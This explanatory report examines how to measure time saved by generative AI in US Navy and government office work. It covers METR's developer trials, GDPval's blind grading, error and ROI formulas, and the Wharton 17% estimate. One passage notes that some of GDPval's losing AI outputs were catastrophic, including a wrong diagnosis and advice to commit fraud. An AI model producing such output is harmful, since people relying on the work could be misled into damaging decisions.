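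The measured saving also depends on the choice of task. The maintenance summary takes 63% less time with AI, but it took only four hours a week without it, so the 150 minutes saved are about 6% of a 40-hour week. In a stronger case described by METR, someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest gets 2.5 times as much done overall. Savings across a whole week are therefore much smaller than savings on a single task. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) puts the average reduction in working time at 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, and 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of the users reported almost no change, while a small group saved more than 20% and a few worked longer.

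The time AI saves on a task and the time it saves over a week are both legitimate measures, provided nobody presents one as the other. To estimate weekly savings, an office has to list its tasks before trying AI on any of them and then report every result, including the ones where AI was slower.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The hardest error to spot is counting time saved on tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose the petty officer starts producing a weekly chart of fault trends. It takes 30 minutes with AI and would take five hours by hand, so an entry could list a saving of four and a half hours a week. But nobody would have spent five hours on that chart, so the department has a new chart and 30 minutes more work each week.

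METR (2026) illustrates the general problem in a note on uplift, its term for the factor by which AI raises productivity. The example is an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request (a package of code changes submitted for review) each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each a day. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so the daily output becomes four documents and eight pull requests.

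The measured gain depends on which list of tasks is timed. The old list took eight hours and would now take six, a speedup of 33%. The new list takes eight hours and would once have taken twelve, a speedup of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, METR shows that the gain in value lies between the two. Timing the old list leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster, while timing the new list counts the extra work as if the engineer would have chosen to do it without AI. The range is much wider in METR's second example, where AI makes one task five times as fast. The old list gives a speedup of 67%, the new list gives 200%, and the gain in value is 124%.

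METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone takes on only because AI made it easy, and that adds much less value than one would infer from the time figures. Such jobs seem to be common, at least in software. METR cites an internal survey at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened. One METR employee said the same of about half the estimated working time in a small sample. Epoch AI, a research group, treats its estimate of the effort behind a software project as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

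In its diaries, the Department for Business and Trade asked people whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, it counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4 and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, presumably because civil servants have to draft documents anyway. The rule is strict, since a new chart may be worth far more than the 30 minutes it took, but that would be a different kind of benefit from the time savings reported through the portal.

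### Letting chance decide

Random assignment removes several of these errors. The petty officer could put twelve slips in an envelope, six marked "AI" and six marked "by hand", and draw one each week before looking at the records. Chance would then determine how busy weeks, new formats and growing experience were divided between the two methods, and each week's records would be new. Because the summary was due anyway, nobody could substitute a task invented for the test.

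Twelve weeks are enough to detect a large effect. If the time for a summary typically varies by 40 minutes from week to week, the difference between two six-week averages will be off by about 23 minutes through chance, so a saving of 150 minutes would stand out but one of 20 minutes would not. If AI does save 150 minutes a week, the six weeks without it would take 15 more hours of the petty officer's time.

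Public offices can run randomized trials of AI. The Central Bank of Ireland assigned AI at random in a trial with 143 staff, described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025). The staff did one task that tested their understanding of documents and another in data analysis. According to the trial's public registration, they first did a task to measure each person's starting level. They also reported their own times, and random assignment does not make those reports more accurate.

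### Whether people can judge their own savings

An office has reason to measure how much time AI saves because its staff may not know. The best-known evidence for this is METR's randomised trial of early 2025, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed real jobs on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 jobs, which took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

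The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, predicting reductions of 38% and 39%.

The programmers had reported the time for each job themselves. Their own records showed a slowdown, yet when asked for an overall impression, they still believed AI had sped them up. They were not bad at judging time in general, since they forecast reasonably well which jobs would be long and which short. This is the strongest argument for the way the Navy's first two steps work, because two times, each written down when the work ends, can reveal a difference that the person who recorded them has not noticed.

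Screen recordings partly show how the programmers spent their time. With AI allowed, they spent less of it writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. The tools tested are several generations old, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the result to other settings or later models. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were an estimated 4% faster. Both margins of error include zero.

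METR does not trust these numbers, because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Since the missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain from AI, METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

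One participant in the first trial also wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that they had held back important or daunting tasks for the same reason. This may have made AI look somewhat worse in 2025, but it can't explain why the programmers misjudged the tasks they did submit.

More recently, Yu and colleagues found that people also misjudge AI's time savings on much simpler work. They gave members of the public 24 tasks, such as spelling checks, sums and summaries, none of which should take more than five minutes. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds a task, but it saved 7.5, too little to distinguish from zero. They estimated their unaided speed accurately, but expected a task with AI to take 43.3 seconds when it took 86.2. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. People assigned to use AI on two tasks were afterwards more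 inclined to think it faster, and chose it more often.

A likely reason is that AI makes work feel easier. In the companion paper, participants with AI reported less mental effort even though they took just as long, and less effort may feel like less time. The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, but a better one would not greatly change the result on such small tasks, because GPT-4o already replied almost instantly and participants spent their time typing the question and reading the answer.

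Heavier users report much larger gains in surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected. METR knew of only one study, its own from 2025, that had compared the same people's beliefs and measured times on the same scale, so nobody knows how much survey respondents typically overstate their gains.

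People also misjudge changes in the time their paperwork takes when AI isn't involved. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* found that when new American billing rules changed what doctors had to document, the measured change in a doctor's documentation time did not predict the change the doctor perceived.

### What carries over to a ship's office

The percentages from METR's trials do not apply to summarising a week of maintenance records, which has little in common with fixing a fault in a million lines of code. The British stopwatch sessions are a closer match. In those sessions, people with Copilot summarised reports in about 70% less time, which makes the invented saving of 63% plausible, but the 70% figure comes from very few people using an assistant from 2024.

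In the first trial, programmers lost more time on jobs they knew well, and that finding probably does apply here. A chief who has written the same summary for ten years may need 150 minutes by hand, while a newcomer needs 300. If both need 90 minutes with AI, the chief saves an hour and the newcomer saves three and a half. An entry that omits the writer's experience therefore leaves out much of the reason for the time saved.

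METR's study made AI look less helpful than it was because participants held back the tasks where it helped most. Contest entrants have a strong incentive to leave out the tasks where it helped least, so the portal's entries could greatly overstate the time AI saves across the Navy's paperwork, even if every timing is honest and exact.

The Navy has one advantage over METR, whose volunteers could leave the study. A commanding officer can decide which weeks the petty officer works without AI and which summaries go into the test. The test would take those 15 hours, and it would have to happen soon, while the office still has people who remember how to write the summary by hand.

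## Checking that faster work is as good

Careful timing can show that the petty officer's maintenance summary takes 90 minutes with AI instead of 240, but not whether the new summary is good enough to use. In the contest's third step, commands should "evaluate quality to ensure outputs remain effective", according to the version GovCIO Media & Research published, and Edwards words it almost identically. Neither account specifies a test, a pass mark or an assessor. The memo may give more detail, or Wagner and Fanelli may have left the matter to each command. Fanelli later told GovCIO Media & Research that the Navy asks people for their biggest impacts "and then we evaluate", but the published remark doesn't explain how.

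The memo's promise of recognition, quoted by SIGNAL Media, mentions only time savings. Under that wording, poor quality might disqualify an entry, but better quality would not raise its ranking.

### Three meanings of "as good"

A summary could be good enough in three senses. It could meet a minimum standard, such as listing every open fault under the right job number. It could match what the petty officer would have written unaided. Or it could meet the needs of its user, here the ship's chief engineer, who uses it to decide which repairs to finish before sailing.

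A draft can pass on some of these definitions and fail on another. Suppose the AI draft lists all 40 open faults correctly, so it meets the standard. It is also more accurate than the old summaries, which usually had a wrong part number, and a colleague who compares the two without knowing which is which prefers the AI version. But the petty officer used to add a line whenever a mechanic doubted that a repair would last. The records list the fire pump only as repaired, so the AI draft leaves out the mechanics' doubts about it, and the chief engineer sails without knowing about them.

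*DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI on tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, includes a similar case. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. She needed to know this because, even if every statement in the advice was true, she could lose the tax break if the sale fell through and she sold after that deadline.

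The definitions can also disagree the other way. If the chief engineer reads only the five most urgent faults, a clumsy AI summary that gets those five right is as useful to him as a polished one. "Remain effective" seems to allow such a summary, even though it is worse than the petty officer's own work.

Each definition also needs a different assessor. Anyone with a checklist can apply a minimum standard, and a colleague in the same trade can compare two unlabelled summaries. Only the chief engineer can judge whether the summary helped, perhaps weeks after the petty officer files the entry.

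### The cost of drafts that fail

Whichever definition a command picks, some AI drafts will fail it, and someone has to redo the work. Let H be the time the task takes unaided, M the time spent prompting, R the time spent checking and editing, and w the share of drafts that are acceptable after that. If the petty officer throws away each failed draft and writes the summary by hand, then on average:

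Time with AI = M + R + (1 − w)H

Expected saving = H − time with AI = wH − (M + R)

With H = 240, M = 30 and R = 60, the saving is 150 minutes if every draft is acceptable. If nine in ten are acceptable, the saving falls to 0.9 × 240 − 90 = 126 minutes. Each further percentage point of unacceptable drafts reduces it by 2.4 minutes. The saving reaches zero when only 37.5% of drafts are acceptable (w = 0.375), because the petty officer then spends as much time on prompting and checking as the good drafts save.

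An entrant who times only one good week will record 150 minutes and miss the failures. The entry has to average over all the weeks, including those when the AI draft was discarded.

The formula may understate the saving because it treats a failed draft as worthless, when the petty officer could prompt again instead. If each new attempt has the same 90% chance of success, the average time with AI is 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 minutes, and the saving is 140 minutes. But a draft often fails for a reason that a second attempt won't fix, such as a missing record.

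Better tools can also shorten the checking. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a workshop that taught Air Force staff to use Gemini Notebook, which answers from documents the user supplies and cites the source. The citations help only if somebody opens them, but if they cut the petty officer's checking from 60 minutes to 30, the saving at w = 0.9 would rise from 126 minutes to 156.

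### Errors that get past the check

So far the petty officer has caught every bad draft. Suppose instead that one summary in 50 goes out with a serious mistake that the petty officer would not have made by hand. A mechanic fetches the wrong part, a storekeeper reorders it, and together they lose five hours. Averaged over 50 weekly summaries, the loss is 6 minutes a week, which reduces the saving from 126 minutes to 120.

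This burden falls on the mechanic and the storekeeper, not the petty officer. They file no entry, so the portal would still show 126 minutes, and the petty officer might never hear about the part.

The figure is only six minutes because each mistake in this example wastes just five hours of other people's time. If each one wasted 105 hours, say by delaying a ship, the whole saving would be gone. The time a mistake wastes also determines how much checking is worthwhile. Cutting the check from 60 minutes to 20 would add 40 minutes a week to the claimed saving. If each mistake wastes five hours, the ship as a whole still gains unless the lighter check lets through an extra one at least every seven or eight weeks. If each wastes 100 hours, one extra mistake in 150 weeks cancels the gain. A quick skim is therefore reasonable for a summary of parts requests but reckless for a document used to decide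 whether equipment is safe to run.

There is some evidence that office workers often receive poor AI-written work. BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a company that sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. Four in ten said that in the past month they had received "workslop", AI-generated material that looks like finished work but does little to advance the task. They estimated that dealing with each case took them just under two hours. Respondents were relying on memory and could not always know whether AI had written what they received, and BetterUp has a commercial interest in workplace problems. The survey also can't show how much bad work the same colleagues sent before they had AI.

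A single office can't measure rare errors. If someone checked all 46 summaries from a year against the records and found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, three times the rate in the example. Checking two summaries from each of a hundred squadrons that share a prompt would give a far better estimate.

### Blind grading of professional work

The best-known study to combine review time, redone work and independent grading is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned real pieces of their work into tasks. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled versions by an AI and a professional and said which was better, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself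 by name. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a command that relies on one officer's opinion of a summary can expect another officer to disagree fairly often.

Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how long a task would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the job by hand when it fell short. The professionals reported that unaided work took 404 minutes on average, and other experts checked those reports. Review took 109 minutes, as recorded by software. They estimated the chance that the AI's result would be good enough as the share of comparisons in which graders preferred it.

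| Model | Share preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up counting only the AI's working time | Speed-up with review and redone work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the gain shrank to 12%, or about 44 minutes on a 404-minute task, once the time spent reviewing and redoing work was included. GPT-4o would have slowed the professionals down.

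These figures depend heavily on the definition of quality. The calculation counts only wins, so it assumes that an expert starts the task over even when the AI's work is just as good. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing entries were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, so if those ratings are typical, no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use. If w instead counted all work that met a minimum standard, it would be at least 0.82 rather than 0.39, and the saving would be about 218 minutes rather than 44, with the same drafts and review time.

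About 3% of the losing entries were catastrophic, with faults such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is at most 2% of all the work, close to the invented figure of one in 50. The speed-up does not account for the harm such mistakes cause, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the time it takes to review a professional's work and the chance that this work is unusable too, and counting these would favour AI.

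GDPval's tasks resemble Navy paperwork in some ways, and the best models did relatively well on government work. But it leaves out tasks that need personal data, specialised software, conversation with colleagues or much unwritten knowledge, such as the mechanics' doubts about the pump. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length by removing context, and GPT-5 did worse. A prompt copied from another ship may fail for the same reason if its author knew which records to attach and the new user doesn't.

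### Newer scores and harder tests

The models have improved since then. In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74% in an update for a 2026 conference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. If a tie is good enough and review still takes 109 minutes, a professional using GPT‑5.5 would save about 230 of the 404 minutes and work more than twice as fast.

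The same announcement lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. This figure is relevant to early contest entries because people who used GenAI.mil in the spring had Google's models, not OpenAI's. With the petty officer's times, the saving is 72 minutes if w is 0.673 and 114 minutes if w is 0.849.

By July, OpenAI had switched to a different kind of score. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a rating from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on the GDPval tasks. The rating works like a chess rating, and models gain points when judges prefer their work. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an online encyclopedia entry, the judges are themselves AI models, and human experts' work is rated at about 1,000 points. Under the usual formula, GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 means it would beat the experts about 94% of the time. That is higher than OpenAI's own figure of 84.9%, which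 included ties, so the AI judges may be more generous to AI work.

The latest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, put Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November 2026 with 1,866 points, but two competitors were within the margin of error. The scale is fixed by another AI model and has no human baseline. Such a ranking can help a command choose a model, but it doesn't measure how often the model's work is good enough to use.

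Tests on other tasks show that no single w applies to all office work. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) measured accuracy and time for Mercor, an AI-evaluation company. Twelve junior accountants did simplified, well-defined accounting tasks without AI. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took 30 to 180 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under 10 minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

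The study covers only four tasks, and it compares people against AI, not people using AI against people working without it. Mercor also benefits from interest in such tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unaided work is correct. If the petty officer's old summaries were often wrong, an AI summary that is no better may be too poor to use, and the time saved would understate the benefit of one that is better.

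On harder material, the models still fail most of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts in a test of reasoning over professional documents. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12% on specialist tasks in fields such as chip design and finance. Writing the petty officer's summary is much easier than designing chips, but only a trial on the ship's own records could measure w.

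A command also has to decide how strictly to grade the work. In its test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains even one material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. The Navy could apply that rule to part numbers and safety limits, and grade style more leniently.

### A report to Congress in five hours

In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed a far bigger saving than one on a weekly summary. In remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, he described loading "all the papers" into GenAI.mil and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He was speaking as an imagined employee and named no report, so the example is an illustration rather than a measurement. Constantin nevertheless presented it as something staff can now do.

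Michael described the five hours as covering loading the papers and drafting, and did not mention checking. The 200 hours are also ambiguous, because he called them "staffing time". That can simply mean hours worked by staff, but in the Pentagon "staffing" a document also means sending it to other offices for comment and approval. If the 200 hours include that review and the five don't, the two figures end at different stages of the process.

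Some of the saving could remain after counting the time spent on checking and rewriting. Suppose the report contains 300 facts and figures, and someone spends ten minutes tracing each to its source. That adds 50 hours, for a total of 55. If one report in ten still needs rewriting from scratch, the expected saving is 0.9 × 200 − 55 = 125 hours. This is well short of 195 hours but still more than three working weeks for one person.

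Michael did not say who would do this checking. On the risk of errors, he told the audience that there is "risk in everything" and pointed to the platform's guardrails, written policies and training. None of these is the same as having a person compare a particular draft with its sources. Oliverio reported that in February the Pentagon office responsible for monitoring AI systems had filled only three of its ten posts.

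If an error goes uncaught, members of Congress and their staff may act on it when they set budgets or question officials. They would have trouble spotting it because the Pentagon often holds the only underlying data. A wrong figure can also be repeated for years if each report starts from the last one. Some of the 200 hours may also have gone into finding out how a programme was doing, which is useful to the department whether or not Congress reads the report.

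Defenders of the practice can argue that errors in many of these reports do little harm because the reports are repetitive and little read. The claim that they are repetitive is plausible. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO figures showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. AI is well suited to drafting an annual report that follows a fixed outline and updates last year's numbers, and a reviewer can check the draft by looking at what changed. Constantin considers such drafting relatively low-risk because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic.

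That reply works only if the reviewer has time to look, and the hours spent reviewing should be counted too. The number of reports is growing, but that doesn't show that nobody reads them. A report that committees ignore for years may get close attention in the year its programme runs into trouble, when an error would do the most damage. If nobody reads a report, Congress could save all 200 hours by no longer requiring it.

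The potential time savings are modest by the Pentagon's standards. If each of the 1,400 reports took 200 hours and AI cut that to five, the department would save about 273,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 140 full-time staff in a workforce of about 3.5 million. The harm from a few seriously misleading reports could outweigh those savings.

The Pentagon has released almost nothing that would help outsiders judge the quality of GenAI.mil's output. In June, Constantin wrote that it had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal quality assessments. The department did not respond when Rogelberg asked for comment. The nearest thing to a quality assessment is Glassman's conference anecdote, reported by DefenseScoop, about a team that judged its own AI-assisted report to Congress its best in five years.

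## From saved hours to productivity and return on investment

The petty officer's maintenance summary saves the ship about 120 minutes a week, after allowing for failed drafts and the occasional serious mistake. The Navy's gain depends on how people spend those two hours.

Productivity is useful output divided by the labour and other resources used to produce it. The simplest version counts only labour:

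Labour productivity = useful output ÷ hours worked

Suppose the petty officer works 40 hours a week. If AI cuts the time for the same work to 38 hours and the petty officer goes off duty early, productivity rises by about 5% (40 ÷ 38 = 1.053). It rises by the same amount if the petty officer stays and spends the two hours on equally useful work. If the petty officer spends the two hours waiting around, the ship gets the same output from the same 40 hours and productivity does not change, although the contest entry would look the same as in the first two cases.

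Productivity can fall even when a task gets quicker, because output that someone has to redo is not useful. In the observed sessions at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, people with Copilot made PowerPoint slides in under 11 minutes, while those without it took more than 18. But the Copilot slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, and the others scored 5. Very few people took part, so the scores are rough.

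People usually calculate return on investment (ROI) in money:

ROI = (benefits − costs) ÷ costs

To work it out, someone has to put a value on the saved hours, and that value depends on what people do with them.

### What has to happen to a saved hour

First, the time saving has to be real. People often misjudge how much time AI saves them, so the petty officer's figure comes from timings.

The saved time also has to come in blocks long enough to use. Two hours freed from one weekly job are enough to inspect a pump. British civil servants with Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day, or slightly more than two hours a week, but much of that probably came in pieces too short for an inspection, such as two minutes on an email or five on a search.

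The petty officer then has to spend the saved time on other work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85% of Danish chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. About 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, which may improve the result or may be unnecessary polishing.

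The other work also has to be useful. An extra inspection of the fire pump could prevent a breakdown at sea, but a second weekly chart adds nothing if the department head already ignores the first.

Finally, the next stage of the process has to be able to use the extra output. If the petty officer's inspections find three more worn seals but the ship has no spares, the fault list gets longer and the crew repairs no more pumps. Likewise, finishing a summary on Thursday instead of Friday changes nothing if the chief engineer reads it on Monday.

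Modest losses at each step compound. If 70% of the saved time comes in usable blocks, 70% of that goes to other work, and 70% of that work is useful, about a third of the saved time produces useful output (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

This accounting can undervalue rest. A tired sailor who sleeps two more hours a week produces nothing while asleep, but may make fewer mistakes on watch. A command could reasonably count that as a benefit, provided it says so and does not also count the two hours as extra work.

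### The petty officer's return on investment

120 minutes a week comes to 92 hours over 46 working weeks. At an assumed $50 an hour, those hours are worth $4,600. The costs are $500 for the ten hours of set-up and $300 for the tool, or $800 in total. If the petty officer uses every hour well, the ROI is (4,600 − 800) ÷ 800, or 475%.

| Share of the 92 hours used well | Value | ROI in the first year |
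|---|---|---|
| All | $4,600 | 475% |
| One third | $1,533 | 92% |
| About 17% | $800 | 0% |
| One tenth | $460 | −43% |

Every row uses the same measured time savings. The project breaks even if about 17% of the saved time, or 16 hours a year, is spent on work worth $50 an hour. Because this threshold is low, cheap AI tools can be a good investment even when much of the saved time isn't used productively.

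The table slightly overstates the return. The 120 minutes are net of the six minutes a week that a mechanic and a storekeeper lose to the AI's rare mistakes. That deduction should not shrink with the share of time used well, because the mechanic and storekeeper lose the full six minutes however the petty officer spends the saved time. Deducting all six minutes raises the break-even share from 17% to about 21%.

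In the second year, the set-up is already paid for, so costs fall to $300 and the project breaks even at 6.5%, unless the petty officer has to rewrite and retest the prompt because of a new model or a change in the records.

ROI is a ratio, so a small project can have a high ROI but gain the Navy little money. An entry that costs $50 and returns $500 has an ROI of 900% but a net gain of only $450. The maintenance summary has about half that ROI but can gain the Navy $3,800. Anyone who ranks projects should consider both ROI and net gain.

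### Capacity and cash

None of the $4,600 would appear in the Navy's accounts, because petty officers and salaried civilians are paid the same whether the summary takes 90 minutes or 240. The Navy gains capacity, since people it already pays have time to do something else. The $50 an hour is an estimate of what that capacity is worth. The true value may be higher or lower; for example, two hours that prevent a delayed sailing are worth far more than $100.

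However, somebody does spend the $300 for the tool, so in cash terms the Navy ends the year $300 worse off, even if the ROI is 475%. Both figures are correct, but a budget officer who reads "$4,600 saved" and cuts the ship's budget by that amount has mistaken the value of saved time for cash.

Saved time saves the Navy money only if it leads the Navy to spend less on something, such as civilian overtime, contractors, a software licence or a post left empty when someone retires. Each of these cuts needs a separate decision by someone with authority over money or posts, which a petty officer usually lacks. The time savings must also be large enough to act on. If twenty people each save two hours a week, the total equals one full-time job, but all twenty people are still needed.

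### Reinvesting the time or dropping the work

Fanelli told SIGNAL Media that people should reinvest the time they save, which is his answer to the problem of wasted hours. That is the right condition, because reinvestment is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. But the memo's four steps, as published, do not check whether people reinvest the time.

It would also help to ask participants what they did in the hours they saved that they would not otherwise have done. The petty officer might answer "inspected 14 more pumps", which the chief engineer could confirm from the maintenance records. Some answers would be vague or flattering, but the organisers would still learn more about productivity from them than from measuring the minutes saved more precisely.

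Fanelli's other answer is to stop doing low-value work, which saves more time than using AI wherever it is possible. If nobody needs the maintenance summary, dropping it frees all 240 minutes a week, or 184 hours a year. That is twice what AI saves, and it requires no tool and no checking.

AI could also make useless work harder to eliminate. A report that takes four hours a week annoys people, and eventually someone asks why the ship produces it. That question may never come up if AI cuts the time to 90 minutes. A command that follows Fanelli's advice would therefore ask whether it needs a report before helping anyone write it faster.

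### The purchasing team that works "as if we were 30% larger"

Shaele Baker's claim about her purchasing team at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division is a good one to test because her office handles many small, similar orders, which are unusually easy to count. She automated approvals for government purchase cards, which work like company credit cards. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes its purchase-card programme as a way to streamline small purchases and cut paperwork.

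If the team works as if it were 30% larger, the same people handle 30% more work in the same hours, so each piece of work takes about 23% less staff time (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77). If approvals were only half of the team's work and nothing else changed, the time spent on approvals would have to fall by 46%. A cut that large is plausible for a process with a lot of copying and checking of forms, but it is more than the 30% figure suggests.

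To confirm it, someone would compare the number of orders completed per hour of the team's work in the six months before the new system with the number in the same six months a year later. The months should match because federal offices tend to buy more as the fiscal year ends in September. Orders are a better unit than dollars, since higher prices or a few expensive items can raise the total. The hours should include the time Baker, who had to teach herself software engineering, spent building the software and any time she now spends maintaining it. Someone would also have to check a sample of orders, because an approval system can become faster by letting through purchases that break the rules.

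Baker also wrote that the team makes its purchases "significantly faster". Purchases can speed up without saving much staff time, for example if an order that used to wait four days in someone's inbox now goes through in one. And if the range where Baker works sends no more orders than before, her team has spare capacity but no extra output until it takes on more work.

Faster purchases may be the more valuable of the two gains. Baker says the team supports critical test events, and one missing part could presumably hold up a test that involves dozens of people. Comparing the number of tests delayed by late purchases before and after would show whether these delays have become less common.

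### How Wharton researchers arrived at 17%

*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) estimates that generative AI could raise the output of active-duty personnel and civil servants across the whole US military by "as much as 17%". Stiles is a technology adviser, and Netessine is a professor at the Wharton School, whose Mack Institute published the report four months before GenAI.mil opened.

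The Mack Institute sorted about 1.9 million people into five groups, paired each group with a civilian occupation from an earlier study of AI, and increased the group's annual hours by the gain from that study. It did not time any military work. The first four columns below come from the institute's appendix, and the last is calculated from its figures.

| Military group | People | Civilian stand-in | Gain applied | Extra hours of output a year |
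|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | 132,220 | Call-centre workers | 14.0% | 39 million |
| Intermediate office work | 69,612 | People doing mid-level writing tasks | 40.0% | 58 million |
| Technical and specialised roles | 26,322 | Programmers | 55.8% | 31 million |
| Field-based operational work | 824,666 | Physicians | 6.5% | 111 million |
| Administration and knowledge work | 849,046 | Consultants | 25.1% | 443 million |

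The total is 682 million hours, or 17.2% of the hours these people are assumed to work. It equals the labour of about 328,000 full-time staff.

Almost two-thirds of the gain comes from the last row, so the estimate depends mainly on whether 849,046 military administrators would benefit as much as the consultants did in one experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) cites the same experiment as evidence that AI can make results worse when people use it for the wrong tasks.

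Physicians are the oddest choice to stand in for people in field-based operational work, because in the original study they took longer over each case when they used GPT-4. A footnote in the Mack Institute's appendix reports this. Stiles and Netessine assume that the delay will pass as people get used to the tools, and that fewer errors will eventually mean less rework. They may be right, but the calculation counts a measured slowdown as a 6.5% gain. Replacing that gain with zero lowers the total to 14.4%.

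The calculation also applies the full gain to everyone in a group for every hour of a 2,080-hour year (40 hours a week for 52 weeks). It makes no allowance for leave, drills or standing watch, or for people who never use the chatbot. It also counts every saved hour as output.

Some of the simplifications make the estimate too low. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, people took 40% less time, which would let them write 67% more per hour, but the calculation adds only 40%. Most of the underlying experiments also used models from 2023 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. The technical potential could well be above 17% by now. But Stiles and Netessine call the figure a potential, and quoting it as a gain the military has made misreads them.

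*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from another group at Wharton, estimates that AI will raise productivity across the American economy by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. This estimate differs from Stiles and Netessine's mostly because it covers the whole economy, including work that AI barely affects, and spreads the gains over decades, while they apply gains from experiments to everybody at once. Arnon's schedule may also be too slow, given how quickly AI has advanced since 2025.

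### Evidence from offices that already use AI

The British civil service has tested AI on work much like the Navy's paperwork. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, twelve public organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

That average comes from a survey with 7,115 respondents. Each chose a range for the time they saved daily, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the midpoint of each range, except the highest, which they counted as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving. The Government Digital Service advises readers to consult other research on how such savings translate into real impact, because its trial gathered usage data and opinions but did not measure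 output. 63% of users believed their productivity would decline without Copilot, which shows that they liked it and thought it useful.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve, did look for signs of higher productivity among its 1,000 licence holders, about 70% of whom had volunteered. It found no robust evidence of an increase. Some interviewees had used the saved time for policy work or strategic thinking, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime. Six colleagues without licences told evaluators they had not noticed any improvement in the licence holders' output.

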